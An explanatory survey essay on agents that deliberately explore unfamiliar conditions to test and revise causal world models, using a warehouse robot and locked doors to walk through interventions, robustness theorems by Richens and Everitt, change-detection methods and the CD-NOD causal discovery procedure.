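# Agents that seek out unfamiliar regions to test and refine their causal world models

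## What the proposal says and the ideas it rests on

Most machine learning methods assume that new data will resemble the data used for training. When it doesn't, performance usually drops, and engineers treat the change as a problem to contain. The change also gives evidence about what causes what, as when an action that used to work stops working. An agent (a robot or program that chooses its own actions) could look for such failures where its model of the world may be wrong, and correct the model before a task depends on it.

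The proposal combines ideas from causal discovery (inferring cause and effect from data), research on curiosity in artificial agents and on machines that keep learning, and a line of animal psychology that began with experiments on rats in mazes in the 1920s. No single paper sets out the whole proposal.

### The robot and the locked doors

A warehouse robot that carries boxes between rooms might spend its first month in the east wing, where nobody locks the doors, and learn that pushing a door opens it. If the manager then sends it to the west wing, where the doors are locked, pushing won't open them.

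In the east wing, the robot learned a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next given the present situation and an action. Its prediction for "push" was right nearly every time in that wing but is wrong nearly every time in the other. This difference between the probabilities that held in earlier data and those that hold now is called a *distribution shift*. The robot faces *non-stationarity* if the process that produces its data, or the part of that process it sees, changes over time, as it would if guards locked different doors on different days.

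Three variables matter here: whether the robot pushes, whether the lock is on, and whether the door opens. A *causal graph* draws an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so push → open ← lock. A *mechanism* is the rule that fixes the probabilities of one variable given its direct causes. For the door, the rule is that it opens if the robot pushes and the lock is off. The probability of any combination then splits into one factor per variable:

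p(push, lock, open) = p(push) × p(lock) × p(open | push, lock)

The move to the west wing changes p(lock) but not the mechanism for opening doors. To a robot with no variable for the lock, the mechanism itself seems to have changed, because p(open | push) has fallen from near one to near zero.

Suppose each west-wing door has a lamp that turns green when a guard releases the lock from a console. A robot that only watches will find that doors tend to open when their lamps are green. If it screws in a green bulb itself, the door stays shut. Screwing in the bulb is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside and so cutting it off from its usual causes. The notation is do(lamp = green), and p(open | do(lamp = green)) can be far lower than p(open | lamp = green). The guard's console is a confounder, a hidden common cause of the green lamp and the opening door. *Causality in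 the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025), a review of human causal thinking written for machine-learning researchers, defines a causal model by its ability to distinguish what an agent does from what it observes.

In the formula, an intervention replaces the factor for the variable that was set and leaves the other factors unchanged. A distribution shift can have the same form. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats shifts as interventions on a causal model, so the west wing is modeled as the east wing after the intervention do(lock = on). A change can therefore teach the robot about cause and effect, because it resembles an experiment that someone else ran.

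The robot's task reward comes from delivering boxes, so it earns nothing for studying locks. An *intrinsic reward* is one the agent computes for itself from what it learns or controls, such as how much better it has become at predicting doors. Suppose such a reward leads the robot to discover that a key card in the guards' office opens the west wing, a week before any delivery requires it. Learning that serves no present goal and shows only when a later goal requires it is *latent learning*, a term that *Latent learning* (2025) traces to Blodgett's 1929 maze experiments with rats and to Tolman's later work.

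### Coping with change, predicting it, seeking it

Most research on changing data aims to help agents cope with the changes. Robustness means training the robot on such a variety of doors that one way of behaving works tolerably on all of them. Continual learning means that the agent keeps learning after each change while trying to retain its old skills. The usual failure is catastrophic forgetting. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), an older survey that established much of the field's vocabulary, gives the example of a taxi-driving agent that meets the morning rush, the lunch hour and the evening rush in turn. If the agent tunes itself to the current period, it forgets what it learned in the others.

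Claims that an agent can cope with changed conditions are often too broad, since a robot that copes with dim lighting may still fail when doors are locked. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts that can shift: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and the reward. Across published benchmarks and the paper's own small grid-world experiments, the ranking of methods varied with the part that shifted, and no method was best under all the shifts.

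*Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) describes two classification tasks that alternate at a fixed interval, where no single rule does well on both. A continual learner with enough experience of both tasks switches rules shortly after each change, because it needs at least one new example to detect the change. A prospective learner also learns the schedule, so it switches on time. Formally, it takes the data up to the present and outputs a sequence of rules, one for each future moment. It is judged by how close that sequence stays to a reference sequence over the long run. For example, if the guards lock the west wing at six every evening, a robot that learns prospectively would learn this schedule and make its deliveries there at five.

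The Collective supported this by showing that two standard online methods fail on tasks that swap every 500 steps. When the labels were flipped between tasks, one method's error jumped at every swap, and the other method never learned the second task. They did not compare these methods with a prospective learner. They conjectured that some sequences of change can be learned only by anticipating them and that others cannot be learned at all, but they offered no measure to distinguish the two.

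Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, later let the learner act. Their agent foraged along a track of seven cells where food appeared alternately at two patches. It converged orders of magnitude faster than reinforcement learning methods (which learn by trial and error from rewards), even when those methods had access to the time. The set-up assumes, though, that the food schedule does not depend on where the agent is, so the agent's choices affect what it collects but not how the world changes.

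A robot on its first day in the west wing can't anticipate changes there because it has no past experience to extrapolate from. The third attitude addresses this gap by seeking change out. In *Prospective Learning*, a blog post that shares its title with the Collective's paper, Kording comes close to this idea with a rat that explores for shortcuts it could use if it ever has to flee, and says prospective learning should complement curiosity with long-term planning. The nearest published work to the full proposal is *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025), whose agent intervenes to check causal links and to find "meta states", which are hidden conditions, such as a lock, that determine which causal graph applies. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026), an agent entering a new environment first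 runs a set of probing actions, such as lifting cubes of different weights. It chooses these actions for their *information gain*, which is how much it expects an observation to reduce its uncertainty about its model.

### The proposal as a loop

Put together, the proposal has the agent repeat these steps for as long as it operates:

1. Act on the current world model and record where its predictions fail.
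2. Work out what kind of change could explain a failure.
3. Choose an unfamiliar region where the model may be wrong and where more data would help.
4. Intervene there, in a way that separates the remaining explanations.
5. Revise the part of the model that the results contradict, and keep the rest.
6. Store what it learned, including whatever no present task needs.

The agent's exploration must never do more harm than the knowledge gained is worth, and someone must always be able to check that its world model has improved.

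The loop is useful only if several things are true of the world and the agent. First, some features of the environment must stay stable, because, as Khetarpal and colleagues point out, an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal to learn from. A causal model must also be useful enough to justify the effort of building it. A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) restates, gives formal support for this second condition. It shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that does nearly as well as possible after every local intervention already determines an approximate causal model of the parts of its environment that matter to its goals.

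Step 5 makes sense only if changes are local, meaning that a typical change touches one or a few mechanisms. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) proposes this as a hypothesis, with an agent locking some doors in a labyrinth as one example. The reasons are that people can often explain a change in a single sentence, and that an action happens at one time and place, so it can directly affect very few high-level variables. But changes look local only in the right variables. A robot that stores its world as camera pixels has no "lock" variable to revise. And if the west wing also has heavier doors, worse light and slippery floors, one failed push has many possible explanations.

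The agent must also distinguish *reducible uncertainty*, which more data would remove, from random noise. Otherwise it may keep testing a door that sticks at random. It must be able to carry out its experiments, and Lange and Kording acknowledge that physical limits, ethics or cost rule some interventions out. Finally, it must retrieve what it stored when a later task calls for it. Locality and the feasibility of experiments seem the weakest of these assumptions, because they depend on the building at least as much as on the robot, and a better learning method can't make them true.

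### Changes the agent brings about itself

So far the guards have done the locking, which is an example of what Khetarpal and colleagues call *passive* non-stationarity, meaning change that does not depend on the agent's behaviour. In *active* non-stationarity, the agent's behaviour affects how things change, and in the hybrid case both kinds of change occur. If z is the world's current condition, a passive world moves to its next condition, z′, with probability p(z′ | z), and an active one with probability p(z′ | s, a, z), where s is the present state and a is the agent's action. In 2020 the clear majority of continual-learning experiments were passive, although Khetarpal and colleagues judged the hybrid case the most representative of many real applications.

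An agent that mistakes change it caused for change from outside can keep making things worse. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy robot that gets a daily reward of 8 for walking to its task and 10 for running. Running wears out the motors, which lowers later rewards for both. Suppose each run cuts all later rewards by 5 per cent. By the sixth day, the reward for running is about 7.7, less than the 8 the robot would still get if it had always walked. But walking would now bring the worn-out robot only 6.2, so running still looks better. A method built for passive change would treat the decline as having outside causes and keep choosing to run. In the warehouse, a robot making the same mistake would shove at locked doors, bend the latches, find that doors open less often than before, and shove harder.

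An agent's actions can also change how other people behave. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls change *endogenous* when a policy provokes it through the strategic responses of others, and warns that stronger policies may provoke larger shifts. For example, guards who see a robot trying every door handle may start locking the east wing as well.

An agent's behaviour can also alter its data in a looser sense, when the agent moves somewhere new, and the literature does not agree on what to call this. The west-wing doors were locked before the robot arrived, so only the robot's position changed. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* counts such cases as non-stationarity, with the example of a person who moves to a different country. Wibowo and colleagues would class it as a gap in the data's coverage and reserve "shift" for a change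 in one of their five parts. The difference matters in practice for an agent that seeks out the unfamiliar, because walking into a new wing and forcing a door both yield evidence, but forcing the door also damages the thing under study. The agent needs a record of its own actions to tell the two apart, and the more it explores, the more of the change in its data it will have caused.

Whether anything has changed can depend on what the agent can see. Khetarpal and colleagues show that a decision problem whose dynamics or rewards vary over time is equivalent to a fixed problem with a hidden variable. Their proof simply adds time to the state. But an agent can learn more from a variable like whether a door is locked, which it can test and will encounter again, than from time, since no moment recurs. Under the proposal, much of the agent's task is to replace "doors are different now" with "there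 is a lock, and it is on".

### Two arguments for self-directed learning

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed. People collect the data, devise the training recipe and retrain the model when the world changes. The paper proposes an agent with three parts. System A learns by observation and builds predictive models, but it cannot choose its own data and has difficulty distinguishing correlation from causation. System B learns by acting, which grounds its learning in the consequences of its actions but requires a great many trials. A's prediction errors and uncertainty can serve as intrinsic rewards for B, and B's actions can produce data that A would never get by observation alone. System M is a controller that monitors a few internal signals, such as prediction error, and switches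 between these modes of learning. At the locked door, M would detect the jump in error, suspend the delivery routine, have B try the handle, and pass the results to A.

M would be hardwired and would not learn during the agent's life. Dupoux and colleagues propose designing it with an outer process, modelled on evolution, that simulates whole lifetimes and scores them. Each lifetime yields a single data point, so the process would need millions of them. Nobody has built the system. Dupoux and colleagues call it "a conceptual sketch" and in March 2026 put fully autonomous, broad learners "probably decades away". They also warn that the more freely a system explores, the harder it becomes to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives. A fixed controller tuned in simulation may also misjudge when exploring is worthwhile in a world unlike the simulations, so the original problem of distribution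 shift would recur in the controller.

Lange and Kording argue that the world humans live in is open-ended, meaning that new things keep turning up which no stock of past data covers, and that it is almost always confounded. In their linear example, an outcome y depends on a visible cause x and a hidden one z, so that y = βx + δz + noise. A learner that fits y to x alone gets, on average, β plus δ times the slope of z on x, and more data of the same kind does not shrink that error. The learner can do better through *hypothesis-driven exploration*, which means forming rival explanations and then taking the action most likely to tell them apart. In their light-switch example, someone who only sees the switch and light change together cannot rule out that another person controls both. But flipping the switch at an arbitrary moment and seeing the light come on an instant later rules out a timer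 for practical purposes. The test would fail if an adversary could manipulate the experimenter's own choices, but Lange and Kording think it reasonable to assume that such adversaries are rare.

Both papers are arguments, and neither reports a trial in which an agent that explored this way beat one that did not. The experiments that Lange and Kording cite on this point are mostly about children, such as preschoolers who played more with a toy when they were less sure how it worked. These studies make it plausible that curiosity is useful in a confounded world, but they don't show how much a machine would gain from it without a child's inherited expectations and helpful adults. Lange and Kording also want machine learning researchers to worry less about whether a causal model is *identifiable* (uniquely recoverable from the kind of data available) and more about whether it is good enough to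 act on. This lower standard makes the exploring agent's task easier, but it also makes it harder to tell when the task is finished.

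## Deciding whether the agent needs a causal model

A causal model takes time and experiments to build, and a robot that never leaves the east wing can do without one. Pushing opens the doors there, so understanding locks would not help the robot deliver more boxes. The case for a causal model depends on how the agent performs when conditions change. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that an agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its design or training.

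### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem measures performance by *regret*, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy. (A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision.) If U is the agent's score, π its policy and π* the best policy, the regret is

δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π]

The shifts in the theorem are *local interventions*. Each one replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f depends only on v. Examples include fixing a lock in the "on" position, reversing every lock, and moving an object by a set distance. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which one of several interventions occurs at random. The agent learns which shift has occurred and must respond with a policy for it.

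If all those policies are optimal, they determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the score, even variables the agent never observes. If each policy has a regret of at most δ, they determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent whose causal model has small errors can find policies whose regret is proportional to those errors. Earlier researchers had established the converse for exact models.

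The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect anything in the environment that affects the score. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, but opening a door to deliver a box does not. The proof also assumes that no single policy is best under every shift. If an open corridor connected all the rooms in the warehouse, the robot could always use it and would never need to know about locks. The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely tuned ones a variable has no effect on the agent's decisions, for example because it changes how widely the score varies but not its average.

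The agent's task is easier when it is told which shift has occurred, so it would need at least the same knowledge if it had to infer the shift itself. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* addresses that harder task. Its agent keeps a joint belief about the current state and which intervention has changed the environment, and updates this belief after each observation. The paper proves that, over a finite planning horizon, the value of acting on this belief is piecewise linear and convex, as in ordinary planning with hidden states. Standard planning algorithms therefore still apply, although the paper reports no experiments with them.

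### How a switched bet reveals a probability

The proof treats the agent as a black box and relies on finding the shift at which its decision changes. Suppose an agent bets each morning on whether a door is locked, and scores one point if right. Let X = 1 if the door is locked, and let p = P(X = 1). An observer who knows the scoring rule but can't see the door wants to find p from the agent's bets alone.

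The observer has a guard lock the door with probability q and otherwise leave it as it was, and tells the agent the value of q. The probability that the door is locked is now

P(X = 1) = q + (1 − q)p

An optimal agent bets on "locked" if this is above 0.5 and on "unlocked" if it is below. Suppose the agent bets on "unlocked" when q = 0. It will certainly bet on "locked" when q = 1, so it must switch somewhere in between, at the point where q + (1 − q)p = 0.5. Solving for p gives

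p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2. If the agent already bets on "locked" at q = 0, the observer can have the guard unlock the door instead. The agent could not have switched at the right point unless its behaviour depended on p, even though it never stated a probability and may not store one.

An agent with some regret may switch at slightly the wrong point. If the door is locked with probability 0.5 + e, betting on "unlocked" scores 2e points less on average than betting on "locked". An agent with a regret of at most 0.05 must therefore switch while the probability that the door is locked is between 0.475 and 0.525. A switch at q = 0.375 then shows only that p is between 0.16 and 0.24.

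The observer can find arrows in the same way, by fixing every variable except one, measuring its probability, then changing one of the fixed variables and measuring again. If the probability differs, an arrow runs from the changed variable to the measured one. Richens and Everitt start with the direct causes of the score and work backwards. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent that controls its score despite disturbances must take account of the score's causes, then of the causes of those causes, and so on.

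Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, and recovered approximate causal models from the agents' policies. With many variables, the observer would need a vast number of such tests, so the method is more useful as a proof than as a practical tool.

### Many goals in an unchanging world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes it fully, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the storeroom and then finding an engineer, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is now a failure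 rate.

Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of this probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof again relies on forced choices. Suppose a robot will push a door 100 times and must commit at the start to the goal of opening it either at most k times or more than k times. The value of k at which its choice changes is close to the typical number of openings, so k/100 estimates the probability that a push opens the door.

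For example, if P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 for an agent that can handle sequences of 11 steps, and about 0.06 for one that can handle 101. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P = 0.001, with the same δ, the bound at 101 steps is nearly five times P itself, so a very competent robot may not have learned that a door jams once in a thousand pushes. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no useful limit on the probabilities.

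This result supports the proposal less than the 2024 theorem does, because it assumes that the environment never changes. The recovered model predicts where each action leads but does not separate the mechanisms behind those predictions, so the robot could not use it to predict what would happen if the guards changed their routine.

### Decisions that affect the environment

The 2024 theorem does not cover most of what robots do, because a robot's actions usually affect its surroundings and, through them, its score. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, writes that this restricts the result to "a very limited set of decision tasks". Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the restriction by proving that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model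 even when their actions affect the environment. They applied the result to sequences of decisions with partly hidden states.

An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives an example in which the agent's decision affects a binary variable, B, which may in turn affect another, A. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and scores a point if its choice matches A. The observer doesn't know that A = 1 with probability 0.3 when B = 0 and 0.9 when B = 1.

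The observer holds B at 0, and the agent chooses 0. The observer then gradually raises the probability of setting A to 1, and the agent switches when that probability reaches 2/7. (The paper gives 5/7, the probability of leaving A alone.) The formula from the betting example gives the correct value, (0.5 − 2/7) / (1 − 2/7) = 0.3. Repeating the procedure with B at 1 would give 0.9, and the difference would show that B affects A.

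The method in the workshop paper assumes that the agent is exactly optimal and that the observer already knows all the variables, the full scoring rule, how the variables immediately around the decision are connected, and the probabilities of the decision's direct effects. Those effects are among the first things an exploring robot would have to discover, for example by pushing doors and seeing what happens.

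### What the theorems leave open

None of these results shows that the agent's model is explicit. A robot could store a table listing the best policy for every shift, and the theorem would apply to it even though the table contained no graph. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning an observer could in principle compute the model from it. The proposal requires more than this, because an agent must store its mechanisms separately to revise one and keep the rest.

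The theorems also don't show that exploration is the way to acquire a causal model. They assume an agent that already does well and don't address how it learned. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms are causally related, but could have learned this from a textbook.

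The theorem does rule out some ways of learning. An agent that learned only from records of two variables that vary together could not do well under every shift, because such records usually don't show which variable causes the other. It would need extra assumptions or evidence from changes, and the next section explains how changes can show which variable is the cause. But the agent doesn't have to find or make those changes itself. A manager might provide the same evidence by sending the robot through fifty different buildings, and no theorem here compares the two approaches. Ceriscioli leaves open how different kinds of training, such as continual learning, affect the causal knowledge an agent acquires, and mentions steering exploration towards information about causal structure only as a possible application.

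The theorem's premise is also very demanding, since few agents will ever face local interventions on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with a smaller set of shifts to have learned some causal relations but not the whole model. This conclusion seems more useful for most robots. If the locks change from building to building but the floors are always the same, a robot needs to understand the locks but not the floors. A robot that has a month to relearn each new building may not need to start with a causal model at all.

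### When a causal model pays in practice

Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, tested how much causal information helps language-model agents that work through separate services, such as payment, stock and shipping. A shop's logs may show that payment always comes before shipment, but not whether payment authorises the shipment or a hidden trigger causes both. Their method treats the agent's actions in one service as interventions, uses the other services' responses to infer which services affect which others, and lists these causal links in the agent's prompt.

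The first experiments used a simulated system with a hidden common cause of adjustable strength. When the hidden cause was absent, a predictor that learned only from logs did almost as well as one that had the true causal structure. As the hidden cause grew stronger, the gap between their squared errors rose from 0.003 to 16.269. The method needed interventions to find the causal arrows. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, it scored 0 with no interventions, 0.707 at an intervention rate of 0.25, and only slightly more, 0.785, at the maximum rate.

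Errors also add up when one service depends on another. Song and Cai calculate that if each link in a chain has at least a 6 per cent chance of a wrong prediction, the chance of at least one error over nine links is at least 43 per cent.

The results with real language-model agents were mixed. On APIBank, a benchmark in which agents call software tools, agents succeeded in 3.61 per cent of runs with only records of past events, 4.64 per cent with the arrows the method had discovered, and 5.67 per cent with the true arrows. Song and Cai consider this their clearest positive result outside the simulations, because tool calls already come with visible preconditions and effects. But if they divided the 582 runs equally among the three conditions, the agents succeeded 7, 9 and 11 times out of 194, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

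On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, adding causal information lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points in one set of tasks and by 10 in another. When agents were also given a short instruction to stay focused on the customer's main goal, causal information helped instead. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Song and Cai raised the share of correct causal arrows in the prompt from none to all in five stages. The success rates were 30, 45, 20, 35 and 40 per cent, with no clear trend. So a correct causal model may not help an agent that doesn't consult it when choosing an action.

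Song and Cai's explanation is that a bare list of causal arrows competes for the model's attention with the goal, the task history and tool output. They also caution that most of the language-model results come from a single run and several have wide margins of error.

In the simulations, the advantage of the true causal structure shrank steadily as the agent's action carried more information about the hidden cause. In the shop, for instance, the payment record might include a code that shows whether the hidden trigger has fired. A predictor that reads the code could then forecast shipments fairly well from the logs, without a causal graph.

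## Telling what has changed when predictions fail

When a push fails to open a door, the robot has three possible explanations to consider. The door may have stuck by chance, which is noise. The robot may have entered an unfamiliar region where the same mechanisms apply, such as a basement whose fire doors need a harder push than it has ever tried. Or a mechanism may have changed, for instance because guards now lock a door that they used to leave open. (A variable with no causes in the graph, such as the lock, still has a mechanism, which is simply its own probability.)

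### What each mistake costs

A robot that mistakes noise for a changed mechanism will discard a good model whenever a door sticks. *ε-WM* (2026) describes a world model that adapts on a fast and a slow timescale, and requires that a passing disturbance not degrade a good prediction. If the robot instead mistakes a real change for noise, it will keep pushing at a locked door. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) warn that an agent in a changed world may flounder or endanger itself and others.

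Confusing a new region with a changed mechanism also leads to errors. If the robot meets its first fire door and concludes that doors in general have changed, it may discard what it knows about light doors, which is still correct. If the guards have locked a door and the robot adds the failures to its old data, it will average results from when the door was unlocked with results from when it was locked. After 1,000 successful pushes and 20 failures, it will still estimate a 98 per cent chance that the door will open.

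Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, saw signs of this trade-off in simulated data streams. They compared a classifier that kept learning from each new example with one that also had a drift detector, which triggers adaptation when errors rise. When the rules linking the variables changed, the detector's benefit varied. With nonlinear rules, it gave no apparent advantage, and its alarms seemed to lower accuracy in the short term. They hypothesize that clearing the old model helps when new data contradict the old rule, but hurts when the data have only moved into a region the classifier has not seen.

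A common way to separate noise from lack of knowledge, described in the survey *World Models* (2026), is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. The predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where the models extrapolate. If every model gives a door a 90 per cent chance of opening, a single failure is probably noise, but if the estimates range from 20 to 95 per cent, the robot needs more data.

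An agent can detect a changed mechanism by looking for repeated prediction failures in places where its models agree and used to be right. Disagreement among the models does not reveal the change, because models trained on the same outdated data will make the same outdated prediction.

| Explanation | Predictions before the push | Results of further pushes | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The models agree on the odds | Failures stay at their usual rate | Keep the model |
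| New region | The models disagree | Predictions improve with data, and old ones still hold elsewhere | Add the new data and keep the old |
| Changed mechanism | The models agree | Failures persist where pushes used to work | Revise that mechanism and discount old data about it |

These signs can mislead. Models trained only on light doors may all wrongly predict that a fire door will open, and the failure would look like a changed mechanism.

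### Detecting a change from prediction errors

The simplest detectors add up prediction errors until the total is too large to be chance. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) does this with a cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, on the agent's own prediction error. In its basic form, the test keeps a running score:

new score = max(0, old score + error − usual error − allowance)

Suppose a failed push counts as an error of 1 and a successful one as 0, the usual error is 0.1, and the allowance is 0.2. Each failure then adds 0.7 to the score, and each success subtracts 0.3. If the alarm goes off at 2, one stuck door doesn't trigger it, but three failures in a row do, because they bring the score to 2.1. After an alarm, the agent in the paper drops old experience from its memory so that its world model can fit the new conditions.

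Choosing the allowance and the alarm level requires some idea of how large the changes will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues (ICML machine-learning conference, 2025) wanted a detector without such settings. They also rejected falling reward as a signal, because by the time reward falls it may be too late to recover.

Their detector uses a world model that forms a compact description, z, of the present situation from the history so far, h, and the current image, x. It compares probability distributions by their *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With h₀ for an empty history, it treats an observation as normal as long as

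KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

The left side measures surprise, meaning how far the image shifts the description that the model predicted from history alone. The right side measures how much the image helps without any history. In a familiar world, the model predicts the next image well from history, so the left side is small. After a change, that prediction is wrong and the left side jumps. The right side also tends to fall, because the model has not learned to interpret such images.

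Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the detector in small grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot bodies. It raised false alarms at most 1 per cent of the time in every unchanged environment. An earlier detector that applied CUSUM to each observed feature had average false-alarm rates of about 31 per cent on Atari and 28 per cent on the robot bodies. In the grid worlds, the new detector usually flagged changes such as a missing door or swapped controls immediately.

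It did much worse on subtle physical changes. When the damping changed in a simulated four-legged robot, the detector took about 90 to 113 steps to respond, and its scores distinguished changed from unchanged conditions barely better than chance. The older detector was often faster on the robot bodies, but a detector can also catch many changes early by raising many false alarms.

One of their experiments shows that a detector can mistake a new region for a changed mechanism. An agent learned to cross a small map from left to right, through a door, to a goal. It had no reason to look back, so its world model had little data on the door from the other side. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted only contact with the disabled goal as a real change. The detector also flagged unfamiliar views around the door, and its accuracy was 0.49. Accuracy rose to 0.91 when the researchers first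 trained the agent from both sides of the map.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the proposal at this step. Wider exploration before the change left fewer unfamiliar views that the detector could mistake for the change. But this was a single small experiment, and the researchers, not the agent, chose the extra starting positions.

### Why a change shows which variable is the cause

A detector can signal a change without identifying what changed. To find out, the agent can rely on two assumptions. The principle of *independent causal mechanisms* holds that changing one mechanism does not affect the others and gives no information about them. The *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis is the earlier assumption that changes are local, affecting few mechanisms. Under both assumptions, a change gives evidence about the direction of cause and effect.

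Suppose A = 1 means a door is unlocked and B = 1 means it opens when the robot pushes. The guards leave half the doors unlocked, so P(A=1) = 0.5. An unlocked door opens nine times in ten, so P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9. Because some latches are faulty, a locked door opens two times in ten, so P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.2. These three numbers describe the system in the causal direction, from A to B.

Three other numbers describe the same data in reverse, as if opening caused the lock to be off:

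P(B=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

P(A=1 | B=1) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82

P(A=1 | B=0) = 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11

Both descriptions give the same probability to every combination of A and B, so no amount of data from this situation alone can tell them apart. The guards then start leaving 80 per cent of the doors unlocked.

| Description | Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | P(A=1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
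| Causal | P(B=1 given A=1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Causal | P(B=1 given A=0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reversed | P(B=1) | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Reversed | P(A=1 given B=1) | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Reversed | P(A=1 given B=0) | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The causal description needs one new number, compared with three for the reversed description, so an agent that expects changes to be sparse should prefer the causal direction.

The same thing happens if the door's mechanism changes. Suppose the guards go back to leaving half the doors unlocked, but stiff hinges reduce P(B=1 | A=1) from 0.9 to 0.6. The causal description again needs one new number, while the reversed description needs three, because P(B=1) falls to 0.40, P(A=1 | B=1) falls to 0.75 and P(A=1 | B=0) rises to 0.33.

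*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves the general version. If A causes B and either P(A) or P(B | A) changes, then both P(B) and P(A | B) change. The proof assumes that no two effects cancel exactly and that A and B have no hidden common cause. If only one mechanism has changed, the agent can therefore tell from the data whether A causes B or B causes A, whatever form the mechanisms take.

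### CD-NOD: treating time or place as a variable

*Discovery and Visualization of Nonstationary Causal Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a procedure for many variables. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended the procedure under the name CD-NOD.

Most earlier methods assumed a single fixed causal model, so they could give wrong results when data from different conditions were merged. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a variable equals its cause multiplied by 0.3 in one data set and by 0.7 in another, plus noise in both. Some methods find the causal direction by fitting a line and checking that the leftover error is independent of the cause. This check succeeds on each data set alone but fails on the merged data.

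CD-NOD merges the data but keeps a record of where each observation came from. It works as follows:

1. Add a variable C that gives the time or place of each observation. C stands in for whatever hidden conditions differ between times or places.
2. Draw a line between every pair of variables, including C.
3. Test whether each variable is independent of C once some set of the other variables is known. If so, remove its line to C. The lines to C that remain mark the variables whose mechanisms have changed.
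4. Test whether each pair of ordinary variables is independent once some set of the others, possibly including C, is known. If so, remove the line between them. What remains is the *skeleton*, the causal graph without arrowheads.
5. Point each remaining line from C towards the changed variable, and use these arrows to work out other directions.
6. Where two connected variables have both changed, compare how their mechanisms vary.

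In the warehouse, the ordinary variables are push, lock and open, and C is the wing. Suppose the robot can see whether each door is locked but pushes doors regardless. Fewer doors open in the west wing, so "open" depends on C. But among unlocked doors that the robot pushes, the same proportion opens in both wings, so CD-NOD removes the line between C and "open" in step 3. The line between C and "lock" stays. The graph then correctly shows that the locking has changed and the way doors open has not.

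After step 4, the remaining lines connect C to lock, lock to open, and open to push. In step 5, C points to lock. Opening is independent of C only once the state of the lock is known, so the arrow must run from lock to open. If opening had caused locking, opening would have been independent of C even with the state of the lock unknown. Pushing and locking are independent until the robot considers whether the door opened, so an arrow also runs from push to open.

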